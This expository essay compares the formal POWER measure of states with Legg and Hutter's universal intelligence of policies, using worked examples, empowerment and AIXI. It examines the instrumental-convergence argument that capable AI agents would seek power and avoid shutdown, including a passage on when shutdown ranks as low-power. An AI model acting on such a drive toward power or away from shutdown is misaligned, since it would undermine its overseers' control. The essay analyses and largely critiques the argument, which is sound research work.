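# Power as a property of states and universal intelligence as a property of policies

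## The two measures and the question between them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents which act, receive numerical rewards and try to collect as much reward as they can. Its theorists have defined formal measures of intelligence and power. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave a formula for the intelligence of an arbitrary machine. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, gave one for power, written POWER. Both groups describe what they measure in nearly the same words, as an ability to achieve goals.

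The similarity between the two measures bears on a dispute about AI risk, which is whether sufficiently capable AI agents would seek power over people. Many researchers expect that they would, and some philosophers doubt it. If intelligence and power were the same ability, or if having more of one inclined an agent to seek the other, then making AI systems more intelligent would by itself make them more inclined to seek power. Whether the two formal measures support that conclusion is partly a mathematical question, and the answer depends on details that are easy to miss because the measures are worded alike.

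### Agents, worlds and rewards

A woman has a free Saturday in a small town. She is the agent, the one who chooses. Her situation at any moment, such as being at home, in the library or at the station, is the state. In the theory, a state contains everything that affects what can happen next, so it makes no difference how she got there. In each state she has some actions available. From home she can walk to the library or the station, and from the station she can take a train to the coast or to the city. The dynamics of her world describe where each action leads, including any chance involved, such as the coast train sometimes failing to run. The dynamics don't determine what would make a good Saturday.

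That requires a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. If she wants to swim, the coast gets a 1 and everywhere else gets a 0. If she wants to read, the library gets the 1. Each reward function represents one possible goal, and replacing it with another changes the goal but not the world, so the streets and trains stay the same.

A policy is a rule, good or bad, that gives the next action for every state or for every history. "Walk to the station and take the first train" and "stay at home" can each be part of a policy.

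The value of a policy from some state is the reward the agent can expect to collect by following it from there. Theorists usually discount later rewards. With a discount rate of one half, a reward one step away counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. A rate close to 1 makes an agent farsighted, so a swim this afternoon is worth almost as much to it as a swim now. The optimal value of a state is the most reward that any policy could expect from there under a given reward function. If a would-be swimmer at the station has misread the timetable and is about to board the wrong train, the value of her policy is low even though the station's optimal value is high.

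Legg and Hutter use "environment" to mean the dynamics and the rewards together. The agent sends actions and receives observations and rewards. It isn't told the dynamics or the goal, so it has to work out both from what it receives. They compare this to training an animal. A trainer can't explain to a dog what it should do, so the trainer rewards the right behaviour and leaves the dog to find the pattern.

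### Two abilities to achieve goals

Legg and Hutter based their definition of intelligence on the work of psychologists. In ten well-known definitions of human intelligence, they found an individual who interacts with an outside world, can succeed or fail at something in it, and does not fully know it in advance. They condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They had used almost the same sentence two years earlier in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*. The definition requires a goal. They concede that an agent without one might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but say that nobody could observe its intelligence.

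Their example of a coin game shows what the "wide range" adds. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and a player guesses how many will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. Always guessing one is the best strategy if the coins are fair, but it can do badly if they are heavily biased, because the best guess may then be none or two. An intelligent player notices this after some rounds and switches. A policy scores high on universal intelligence by doing well across a great many such games without knowing beforehand which one it is playing.

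Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve goals in general or, in a later wording, a range of goals. Their examples concern an agent's circumstances. Money helps with many goals, physical restraint hinders most of them, and a deactivated agent has no power because it can no longer influence the future. Turner's plain-language companion essay, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, adds that banknotes would be of little use to someone living alone near Alpha Centauri, so even money confers power only in some situations. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and transitions.) Roughly, the formal measure of power at a state is how well the best policy for each reward function could do from that state, averaged over many reward functions. The woman at the station scores well because she has a fair chance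 of being able to get whatever she turns out to want.

POWER is calculated by assuming that an agent follows the best policy for every goal, so it can give odd results for real agents. Turner and colleagues point out that under some policy a given person buys the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that person has the power to win. They also describe a junction with three destinations, two of which lie behind single actions hidden among an astronomical number of others. A neighbouring junction has two destinations that are easy to find. POWER is generally higher at the first junction, but an agent that explores by trial and error is likely to find more destinations at the second. For such cases, they define a variant in which the agent follows the best policy it knows about for each reward function. The table compares this variant with the two main measures.

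| Measure | Holds fixed | Averages over | Policy that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | the dynamics and one state | reward functions | the best possible one for each reward function |
| POWER for a limited agent | the dynamics, one state and the agent's way of choosing a policy | reward functions | the one the agent would actually choose for each reward function |
| Universal intelligence | one policy | computable environments, simpler ones weighing more | that same policy, in every environment |

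A forum exchange, *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources*, tested the boundary between the two main measures. The opening post objected that a billion dollars would greatly increase anyone's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, though nobody would call the money intelligence. A reply said that the money is part of the state of the world, and that Legg and Hutter's measure ignores it because an agent brings only its reasoning abilities into every environment. The first writer responded that charisma and physical strength seem to belong to a person as much as intelligence does, since all three are properties of the body. A further reply said that the formal setting tests an algorithm, which can have social skills but cannot be physically stronger. Charisma may therefore count toward the algorithm's score, while strength has to be part of the environment's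 state.

The reply is right about the formula, but the objection still holds against the one-sentence definition, which does not by itself exclude wealth. The replier also granted that the line is less clear when the agent is part of the world it acts on, as every real agent is.

### From ability to tendency

People do conflate the two notions. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, recalls defining intelligence in conversation as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that the definition amounted to power, and that under it Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. In Patel's view, power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to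 collaborate, and the training that now makes AI systems better at tasks such as coding is not strongly correlated with it. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. In the table's terms, Stalin occupied a state of very high power, which tells us little about how his policy would have performed in a broad sample of other environments.

However, the inference from intelligence to power-seeking rests on an argument as well as a pun. An intelligent agent is good at choosing means to its ends, and power is a useful means to most ends, so an intelligent agent will tend to choose power whatever its ends are. This is a version of instrumental convergence, an idea that the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made prominent. It holds that some intermediate goals serve so many final goals that we can expect agents to pursue them even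 if we don't know what the agents ultimately want. Staying alive is the standard example, since a dead agent can't pursue its goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that most of the proposed examples, including resources, information and self-improvement, are forms of power.

The argument runs together claims that need different evidence. Suppose a neighbour offers the woman a car for the day.

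- She could use it. She drives well, and with the keys in her hand she would get to places that the trains do not reach. This is a claim about her skill once she is in the more powerful position.
- She would benefit from it. This compares two states under her own goal, and it can fail even though the car raises her power. If she wants to read and is already sitting in the library, the car adds nothing to her day.
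- She tends to acquire such things. This is a claim about what she does: whether, Saturday after Saturday, she crosses the road to fetch the keys. She may not, even when she would benefit, because she has not thought of it or has never picked up the habit of asking.

A high universal intelligence score is most directly evidence that an agent could use power, because the score reflects how well the agent's policy does with whatever each environment offers. POWER is relevant to whether an agent would benefit from power, but only on average over goals. Neither directly measures what an agent tends to acquire.

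The critical literature has concentrated on the last step. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, states the thesis of instrumental convergence this way: agents will find power conducive to their goals "and hence will pursue power". The argument depends on the inference marked by "hence". Tarsney, who is more sympathetic, finds at least an element of truth in the thesis but doubts how much it predicts. Without substantive information about an agent's final goals, one often cannot rank its options by power, though prediction becomes easier if the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the catastrophic version of the worry further requires showing that agents care so little about the consequences that they would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity in pursuing power.

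Turner and colleagues prove in an appendix that in some worlds the action that leads to more POWER is a detour for most goals, so it is not true by definition that optimal policies seek POWER.

### Power-seeking as behaviour

Turner and colleagues say that an action seeks POWER compared with another at the same state if the expected POWER after taking it is higher. Anyone who knows the dynamics and the distribution of reward functions can check this without looking inside the agent. The definition doesn't require a wish or an instinct. This is their answer to the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, who argued that the worry is misplaced because artificial intelligence never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct behind the impulse to dominate others.

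A *drive toward power* is a policy's systematic tendency, across goals, to choose actions that lead to states of higher POWER. A woman who goes to the station once may just want to swim, but if she goes every Saturday, whatever she wants that week, there is a pattern to explain. In Turner's theorems, each reward function has its own optimal policies, and any such pattern lies in how many reward functions favour the same action. Legg and Hutter's agent, however, is a single policy that meets one reward signal after another, so one can look for the pattern in that policy's own behaviour.

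The definition also covers agents with a built-in preference for control. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes an agent whose exploration bonus favours states it can control. Its behaviour may look the same as that of an agent that gathers power only as a means to other goals.

A drive toward power also doesn't require a gain at every step. In Turner's essay, a clown steals millions from organised crime and then burns the money. The clown seeks POWER by stealing the money and then gives it up by burning it, and asking whether the clown "is" power-seeking adds nothing to that description. Ordinary consumers are a milder case, since they earn money in order to spend it. A policy that always moved to the most powerful state within reach might never use the power it gained.

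All of this treats a reward function as a goal that some policy serves perfectly, which is a strong idealisation of how AI systems come to behave as they do. In a note added to the essay in May 2023, Turner wrote that it is correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Turner's reason was that the essay gives an unrealistic account of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. This objection concerns how far the theorems apply in practice and does not affect the mathematical relation between the two measures.

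### A fork with four endings

A very small world can show how the measures behave. The agent starts in a state with two actions, left and right. Left leads to L, a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. Right leads to a hub, H, where the agent chooses among three more terminal states, A, B and C. The agent cannot return from the hub to the start.

Each of the four terminal states has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each draw of the four rewards is one possible goal. Only the long-run average reward counts, so rewards collected at the start or at the hub make no difference, and the result depends only on which terminal state the agent reaches.

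The fork resembles a game in Turner's essay, in which the agent can take candy at once or wait a turn and then choose between chocolate and hugging a friend. Going left fixes the ending in one move, while going right keeps three endings open until the next move, when the agent must choose one. An agent with a drive toward power would tend to go right across a wide range of goals. But if an agent knows all four rewards and the highest is at L, its best move is to go left, however capable it is.

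## How the power of a state is calculated

The POWER of a state depends on which futures are available from it. The calculation lists those futures, finds the value of the best one for each reward function, and averages these values. Two corrections then make the average comparable across states and discount rates.

### Listing the possible futures

Suppose the woman with the free Saturday walks from home to the station, takes the train to the coast and stays there. With a discount rate of one half, her time at home counts as 1 and her stop at the station as 1/2. The coast counts as 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on, which adds up to 1/2. These three numbers form the visit distribution of her policy, meaning the discounted number of visits to each state. If the train sometimes fails to run, the numbers are averages over the possible outcomes. If she goes to the library and stays there, her visit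 distribution is 1 for home and 1 for the library. Every visit distribution adds up to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate, so the total here is 2.

The list of all visit distributions from a state depends only on the dynamics, so it is the same for every goal. A policy's value is the sum of the entries in its visit distribution, each multiplied by the reward of its state. If the coast has a reward of 1 and every other state has a reward of 0, the trip to the coast is worth 1/2 and the trip to the library is worth 0. The optimal value is the largest such sum on the list.

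Some visit distributions on the list can be left out. For example, an agent that can stay in either of two rooms can also alternate between them, but one room's reward is at least as high as the other's, so alternating never earns more than staying in that room. Turner and colleagues call such distributions dominated and prove that removing them changes no optimal value.

### Averaging over goals

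The next ingredient is a reward distribution, which specifies how likely each reward function is. The fork's four independent uniform draws are an example. The average optimal value of a state is its optimal value averaged over the reward distribution:

```
V_avg(s, γ)  =  average over R of [ max over f of (f · R) ]
```

Here R is a reward function, f is a visit distribution available from state s, and f · R is the sum of products described above.

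Turner and colleagues give a practical reason to care about this number. If an agent can get from any state to any other, receives tasks from a known distribution, and has as much free time between tasks as it needs, it should wait in the state with the highest average optimal value. An ambulance crew deciding where to park between calls faces a similar problem.

As a measure of power, however, the average optimal value has two defects. It includes the reward of the present state, which the agent already occupies and can do nothing about. It also grows without limit as the agent becomes more farsighted, because the visits add up to 2 at a discount rate of 0.5 but to 100 at 0.99. POWER corrects both:

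```
POWER(s, γ)  =  (1 − γ)/γ  ×  [ V_avg(s, γ) − average of R(s) ]
```

Subtracting the average of R(s) removes the current state's reward. The remaining discounted visits add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes them add up to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the rewards from the next step onward, assuming the best policy for each goal. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

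The subtraction doesn't affect the ranking of states when every state has the same average reward, but it can when the averages differ. For example, a state with a high average reward that leads only to states with low average rewards may have a high average optimal value, but its POWER is low.

The formula does not work directly at a discount rate of 1, because the average optimal value is then infinite. But Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with the discount rate and approaches a limit at 1. That limit is the POWER of a state for a perfectly farsighted agent. The fork example is calculated with this limit, because only the long-run average reward counts there.

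### The values in the fork

The table shows the best achievable long-run reward from three states in the fork: L, the hub H and the start. It lists the values for some sample goals first, then the average over all goals.

| Rewards at L, A, B, C | From L | From H | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.3, 0.8, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
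| Average over all goals (POWER) | 1/2 | 3/4 | 4/5 |

For the goal in the first row, L is a better state than the hub, but the hub has higher POWER because POWER averages over all the goals.

The chance that n independent uniform draws all fall below a number x is xⁿ, so the largest of the n draws averages n/(n + 1). An agent at L has one reward available, so L scores 1/2. An agent at the hub can get the best of three rewards, and an agent at the start can get the best of four, so these states score 3/4 and 4/5. In their own examples, Turner and colleagues obtain values on the same scale, with 1/2 for a terminal state and 2/3 for a state with two lasting options.

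A state in which the agent can do nothing scores 1/2, because POWER measures reward and an agent with no choices still receives the average reward. A score of zero would mean receiving the worst possible reward under every goal.

States can rank differently for less farsighted agents. In another of the paper's examples, one state makes the agent wait a step before choosing among three terminal states, while a second lets it choose between two immediately. With uniform rewards, the first has a POWER of 1/2 + γ/4 and the second has 2/3. The first is higher only when the discount rate is above 2/3, because a less patient agent loses more from the wait than it gains from the third option. Something similar would happen in the fork if the hub also had a uniform random reward and the agent cared only about the next step. The start would then score 2/3, the expected reward of the better of L and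 H, while the hub would still score 3/4.

The calculation takes the dynamics, a state, a reward distribution and a discount rate, but no agent. A beginner and a grandmaster in the same chess position against the same opponent therefore have the same POWER, although the grandmaster is far more likely to win.

### Properties of POWER

A state's POWER is at most the highest reward anywhere in the world, averaged over goals. A state reaches this limit if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and then stay there. In the fork, if the start and the hub give no reward, the limit is 4/5, and the start reaches it.

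When rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, each additional lasting option adds less to POWER than the one before. The second raises it by 1/6, the fourth by 1/20 and the hundredth by about 0.0001. In a world with many lasting options, two states can therefore have nearly the same POWER even when an agent can do far more from one than from the other.

States that the agent can move between freely also have similar POWER. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can get from each of two states to the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. This is because an agent in the worse state can move to the better one, losing only one step of reward. At a discount rate of 0.99 the difference is at most 0.01, and in the farsighted limit it vanishes. The same argument covers longer round trips, but the bound is larger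 because the delay is longer. For a farsighted agent, large differences in POWER come from moves that it cannot undo, such as both moves from the start of the fork.

In the farsighted limit, where only the long run counts, no action can raise an agent's expected POWER, so moving toward high-power states means giving up as little POWER as possible. If an agent can get from one state to another, everything available from the second is already available from the first, and the delay doesn't matter. A penniless student with a sure way to become rich already has all the POWER of being rich. Earning the money raises her POWER only if she discounts the future, because she no longer has to wait for it.

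The power of a state depends on the reward distribution as well as the dynamics. Suppose each goal in the fork gives a reward of 1 to one terminal state, picked at random, and 0 to the others. L then has a power of 1/4, the hub 3/4 and the start 1. The order is the same as before, but each reachable terminal state now adds the same amount, 1/4.

Other reward distributions reverse this order. Suppose L represents shutdown and its reward is drawn uniformly between 0.9 and 1, while the rewards of A, B and C are drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.5. L then scores 0.95 and the hub 0.375. The start also scores 0.95, because the agent can shut down from there, so no state has more POWER than shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward distributions make a terminal state the most powerful. Any claim that shutdown means low POWER therefore depends on an assumption about the goals.

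They respond by comparing each distribution with its rearrangements. Moving the high rewards from L to A, B or C gives the hub a score of 0.95 and L a score of 0.25. Of the four ways to place the high rewards, one favours L and three favour the hub. The general theorem applies when one state's possible futures include a copy of another's, once the states are relabelled. Among all the rearrangements of any bounded reward distribution, at least as many give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less.

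This removes the need to pick a single distribution, but it counts all rearrangements equally. The count is no use to someone who has reason to think an agent's goals favour shutdown, because they have already ruled out most of the cases it includes.

### Actions that seek POWER

Whether an action seeks POWER depends on its expected POWER, which is the average POWER of the states it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. In the fork with uniform rewards, going right leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going left to one with a POWER of 1/2, so going right seeks POWER. An action that led to the hub with probability 2/3 and to L with probability 1/3 would have an expected POWER of 2/3, the same as an action that always led to a state with two lasting options.

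Going right lowers the agent's POWER from 4/5 to 3/4, but it still counts as seeking POWER because going left would lower it more. Under the distribution that favours shutdown, going left is the action that seeks POWER instead.

### Empowerment, a measure without goals

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed an older measure of how well a situation prepares an agent for whatever comes, one that doesn't use rewards. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces it with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

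Empowerment comes from the theory of communication. An engineer can ask how much information a noisy telephone line could carry if the sender used it in the best possible way. The answer is the line's channel capacity, in bits. Empowerment treats an agent's actions as the message and what its sensors register some steps later as the signal received:

```
Empowerment(s)  =  max over p(a) of  I(A ; S')
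```

Here A is the agent's sequence of actions starting in state s, p(a) is the probability of each sequence, and S' is the later sensor reading. The mutual information I(A ; S') measures how much one could learn about the actions from the reading. If actions change nothing, empowerment is zero bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that if actions can reliably produce any of N distinguishable results, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of N, so each doubling of N adds one bit.

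In a world without chance, the calculation reduces to counting the states the agent can reach. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which an agent can step in four directions or stand still. Five moves give 3,125 possible sequences, but on open ground these lead to only 61 squares, which gives an empowerment of about 5.9 bits. An agent in a corner or a dead end can reach fewer squares, so it has less empowerment.

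In the fork, L has zero bits of power and the hub has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The start's power depends on how far ahead one looks. One step can lead to L or H, which gives 1 bit, and two steps can lead to L, A, B or C, which gives 2 bits. The start therefore has less power than the hub at one step and more at two.

Like POWER, empowerment is a property of a situation and not of what an agent does there. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) calls the choice of actions that achieves the maximum "a device for scoring the state". Empowerment counts the results an agent could bring about, whereas POWER measures how much those results would be worth under various goals.

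Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead and ignores the discount rate. Looking ever further ahead doesn't always remove the need to choose, because in one of their examples the result differs between odd and even numbers of steps and never converges.

Their other objection is that empowerment misses how much control an agent has over the states it passes through on the way to a final one. In the first of two small example worlds, the agent can choose an intermediate state and a final state independently, while in the second, its first choice restricts the next. Empowerment is the same in both worlds for any number of steps, because it measures control at only one moment at a time. Yet if one intermediate state and one final state each have a reward, the agent can collect both for certain only in the first world. POWER is higher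 in the first world when rewards are independent, identically distributed and continuous, and the agent is neither wholly shortsighted nor perfectly farsighted.

This second objection applies to the usual form of empowerment but not to every form. Turner and colleagues themselves suggest counting entire paths instead of endpoints, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a measure of that kind, in which the agent can also respond to what it observes along the way. This measure still needs a fixed number of steps, and it also counts paths that no reward function would single out, such as alternating between two rooms.

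Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how much such a count can differ from the ability to achieve goals. In their example, a robot assists a person who has one of four possible goals and three steps to act. If the robot lets the person operate seven switches but blocks every route to the goals, the person has 9 bits of empowerment but cannot achieve any goal. If the robot instead freezes the switches and opens the routes, the person can achieve any of the four goals but has only about 3.7 bits.

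They make this comparison with a measure of goal attainment by Heitzig and Ram Potham, not with POWER. POWER would give the same ranking as the attainment measure if only the four goals carried rewards. But if every state had an independent uniform reward, each of the 128 settings of the switches would count as something a person might want, and POWER would also rank the switches higher for a farsighted person, at 128/129 against 5/6. POWER avoids this mistake only when the reward distribution reflects what matters to the person, and empowerment has no input for that information.

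The two approaches also give different results when every outcome is a possible goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, in which a single action led by chance to one of five outcomes. Their attainment score ranks these states exactly as POWER would if each goal rewarded only one outcome. The rank correlation between that score and empowerment averaged 0.58, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

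## How the universal intelligence of a policy is calculated

The calculation of POWER takes no actual agent as input. Universal intelligence, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), starts from a single policy. It adds up the rewards that this policy would earn in every computable environment, with more weight on the simpler ones. Legg and Hutter write it as follows:

```
Υ(π)  =  sum over μ in E of [ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) ]
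```

Here π is the policy, μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that qualify. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the complexity of μ in bits.

### Histories and rewards

The policy and the environment take turns, starting with the environment. The record of the observations (o), rewards (r) and actions (a) exchanged so far is the history:

```
o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ a₃ ...
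```

Given any history, a policy assigns a probability to each possible next action, and an environment assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward. In the coin game, the action is the player's guess, the observation is how the coins landed, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. If the coins are fair, a guess of one head wins half the time, while a guess of no heads and a guess of two heads each win a quarter of the time. A game with biased coins is a different environment, and the player can tell the two apart only from the history.

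Because rewards come from the environment, changing the goal changes the environment. Changing the rewards at the fork's four endings from 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 to any other set makes it a different environment, although it remains the same world for calculating POWER.

The definition of V must also specify how much early rewards count relative to late ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. A second agent explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles, the first agent has a total reward of 90 and the second has 36. The second agent catches up after 640 cycles and is ahead from then on.

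POWER handles this with a discount rate. But at a rate of 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, and for any planning horizon, some task needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition of intelligence, not a different one for each discount rate, so they require that the total reward an environment gives over its entire history never exceed 1. Within that limit, each environment can give reward on its own schedule. One might give 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 for successive correct answers, while another gives nothing for a million cycles and then gives 1. A policy's value in any environment is therefore between 0 and 1.

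### Which environments count, and for how much

An environment qualifies only if a computer program could calculate its probabilities. The environment can still be random. A very short program can calculate that a fair coin has a one-half probability of landing heads, even though no program can predict the tosses. Without the restriction, most environments would have no finite description, and nobody could test an agent in them on a computer. Legg and Hutter respond to the objection that the real universe might not be computable. They say that no known law of physics is incomputable in this sense, and that a computable approximation would be extremely accurate anyway.

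Infinitely many environments remain, so they can't all have the same positive weight. The weights in Υ come from Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on it too. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but a grader would mark 58 wrong.

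Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string almost always has high complexity because no much shorter program can print it. All computable environments can go into one numbered list, and an environment's complexity is the complexity of its number. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight. On the type of reference machine that Legg and Hutter use, the weights add up to at most 1, so Υ is between 0 and 1. The exact weights depend on the choice of machine.

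An environment's complexity is different from its difficulty. An environment with an intricate structure is complex, but it is very easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its weight is still low, because the weights are meant to favor agents that expect simple explanations, and those explanations have to cover the whole environment, not just a good way of behaving in it.

A policy with a high Υ does well on average but can still fail disastrously in particular environments. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player wins a note only by saying yes. An intelligent player has learned to do so by the thirteenth note, but anyone who says yes to that note gets shot. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may survive by saying no. Yes was still the intelligent answer, given what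 the player knew.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor to justify the weights. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that adding up weighted rewards assumes that success in one environment is comparable with success in another. POWER involves a similar assumption, since it averages rewards across different goals.

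### A worked example

Suppose only three environments existed, with complexities of 3, 5 and 8 bits. The table compares a generalist policy, which does well in the simplest environment and tolerably in the next, with a specialist that has mastered only the most complex.

| | 3 bits | 5 bits | 8 bits | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/256 | |
| Generalist's expected reward | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.129 |
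| Specialist's expected reward | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.020 |

The generalist's score is 0.9/8 + 0.5/32 + 0.2/256, or about 0.129. The specialist's is 0.1/8 + 0.1/32 + 1/256, or about 0.020. A policy that earned the full reward everywhere would score 0.160.

The specialist's perfect performance in the 8-bit environment adds only 0.004 to its score. It would gain as much by raising its reward in the 3-bit environment from 0.1 to about 0.13. The weights vary far more in the full sum. For example, if the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, playing it perfectly would add about 10⁻³⁰¹ to the score.

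### From random actions to AIXI

Legg and Hutter check the formula by ranking a series of agents. An agent that acts at random ranks lowest, apart from agents that try to do badly. It still gets some reward, since some environments give reward whatever the agent does, but it can't exploit even the simplest regularity.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, also scores very low. It earns a high reward in chess, but chess is a single environment with a tiny weight, and Deep Blue does badly in almost all others. Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, but engineers would have to reprogram Deep Blue to play by the new ones.

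A very simple learner does better than either. It keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the highest average reward for the current observation nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random. Many environments have some regularity that this learner can pick up.

A learner that relies only on a table of each action's past rewards fails in an environment that gives a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. The best strategy is to alternate between up and down, but neither action has a better record than the other, so the table doesn't help the learner choose. A learner that also records its last two actions, observations and rewards can find the pattern.

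The second learner still considers only its next reward, which is a handicap in an environment that works like a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward in every cycle. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down in the next cycle gives a much larger reward than resting. Over two cycles, climbing and sliding gives more than five times as much reward as resting twice. A learner that adds up its next two expected rewards will climb, while learners that consider just the next reward climb only when they act at random.

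The ranking is clear because each of these learners can do what the previous one could and more. Legg and Hutter say it is usually hard to prove which of two more complicated agents has the higher Υ. They don't know where humans would rank. People would do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and some learning algorithms might do almost as well.

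AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined before he and Legg proposed the measure, has the highest possible score. AIXI initially treats the weight of each environment as the probability that it is in that environment. It updates these probabilities after every observation and reward. It then considers every possible future exchange and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

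A theorem helps to explain why no policy has a higher Υ than AIXI. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) prove in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* that a weighted score like Υ is proportional to the policy's expected reward in a single combined environment. Acting in the combined environment is like acting in an environment drawn at random, with the weights as the odds, without being told which one was drawn. AIXI has the highest expected reward in the combined environment, though other policies earn more in some individual environments.

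AIXI's rank is not independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter and Legg, notes that AIXI is a learning algorithm. Its proper counterpart among today's systems is a language model's architecture together with its training method. To compare AIXI with a trained model, one would first have to give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a specialised system might do better on a narrow set of tests, and AIXI's advantage is certain only as the set broadens toward all computable tasks.

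### What the score leaves out

Υ depends only on the rewards a policy earns, not on how the agent chooses its actions. The philosopher Ned Block had raised a problem for tests of this kind by imagining a machine that converses like a person but looks up every reply in a gigantic table, and so would seem to have no intelligence at all. Legg and Hutter accept that a large enough table could also earn a high Υ. They reply that it would still be able to solve a huge range of problems, which is what they set out to measure, and that they "simply do not care" how it does so. Their position is consistent, but it means that a high Υ is no evidence that an agent plans or wants anything. A drive toward power also depends only on behaviour, so a look-up table could have one too.

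The measure doesn't count how much computation an agent uses either. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, object that two agents that make the same choices get the same score, even if one needs infinitely more computation and so would never act in practice. Other definitions include limits on resources. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) cites one by the AI researcher Pei Wang, which defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter defend leaving such limits out on the grounds that a smaller brain would not make a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human. Their measure does favour agents that learn from little data, since an agent often loses rewards while it is still learning.

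The formula for universal intelligence leaves out the route a policy takes to its reward, which is the most important omission for the question of power. Suppose that in the fork, L and A both have a reward of 0.5, while B and C have none. One policy goes left to L, and another goes right to the hub and then to A. Both earn the same reward, so this environment adds the same amount to both scores. But when POWER is calculated with uniformly distributed rewards, the first policy's move leads to a state with a POWER of 1/2 and the second's to a state with a POWER of 3/4. An environment in Legg and Hutter's sense doesn't need a list of states, because histories are enough to define it.

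Legg and Hutter acknowledge a problem with treating rewards as part of the environment. If the environment is the whole universe, it seems odd for it to issue rewards to a particular agent, let alone to keep their total below 1. A reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, as pain is when someone touches a hot stove. But an agent with complete control over that interpretation could give itself the maximum reward, which they compare to taking drugs. They say that a more accurate framework would have an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that issues rewards based on the state of the environment, but they left out the goal system for simplicity. The three-part framework is closer to the setting of POWER, in which the dynamics and the reward function are separate.

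### Why nobody can compute Υ

The main obstacle to calculating universal intelligence is K(μ). Finding a 40-bit program for an environment shows that the environment's complexity is at most 40 bits. Showing that it is exactly 40 requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running after any given time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which programs will eventually stop (the halting problem). Complexity can therefore be estimated from above but not, in general, calculated.

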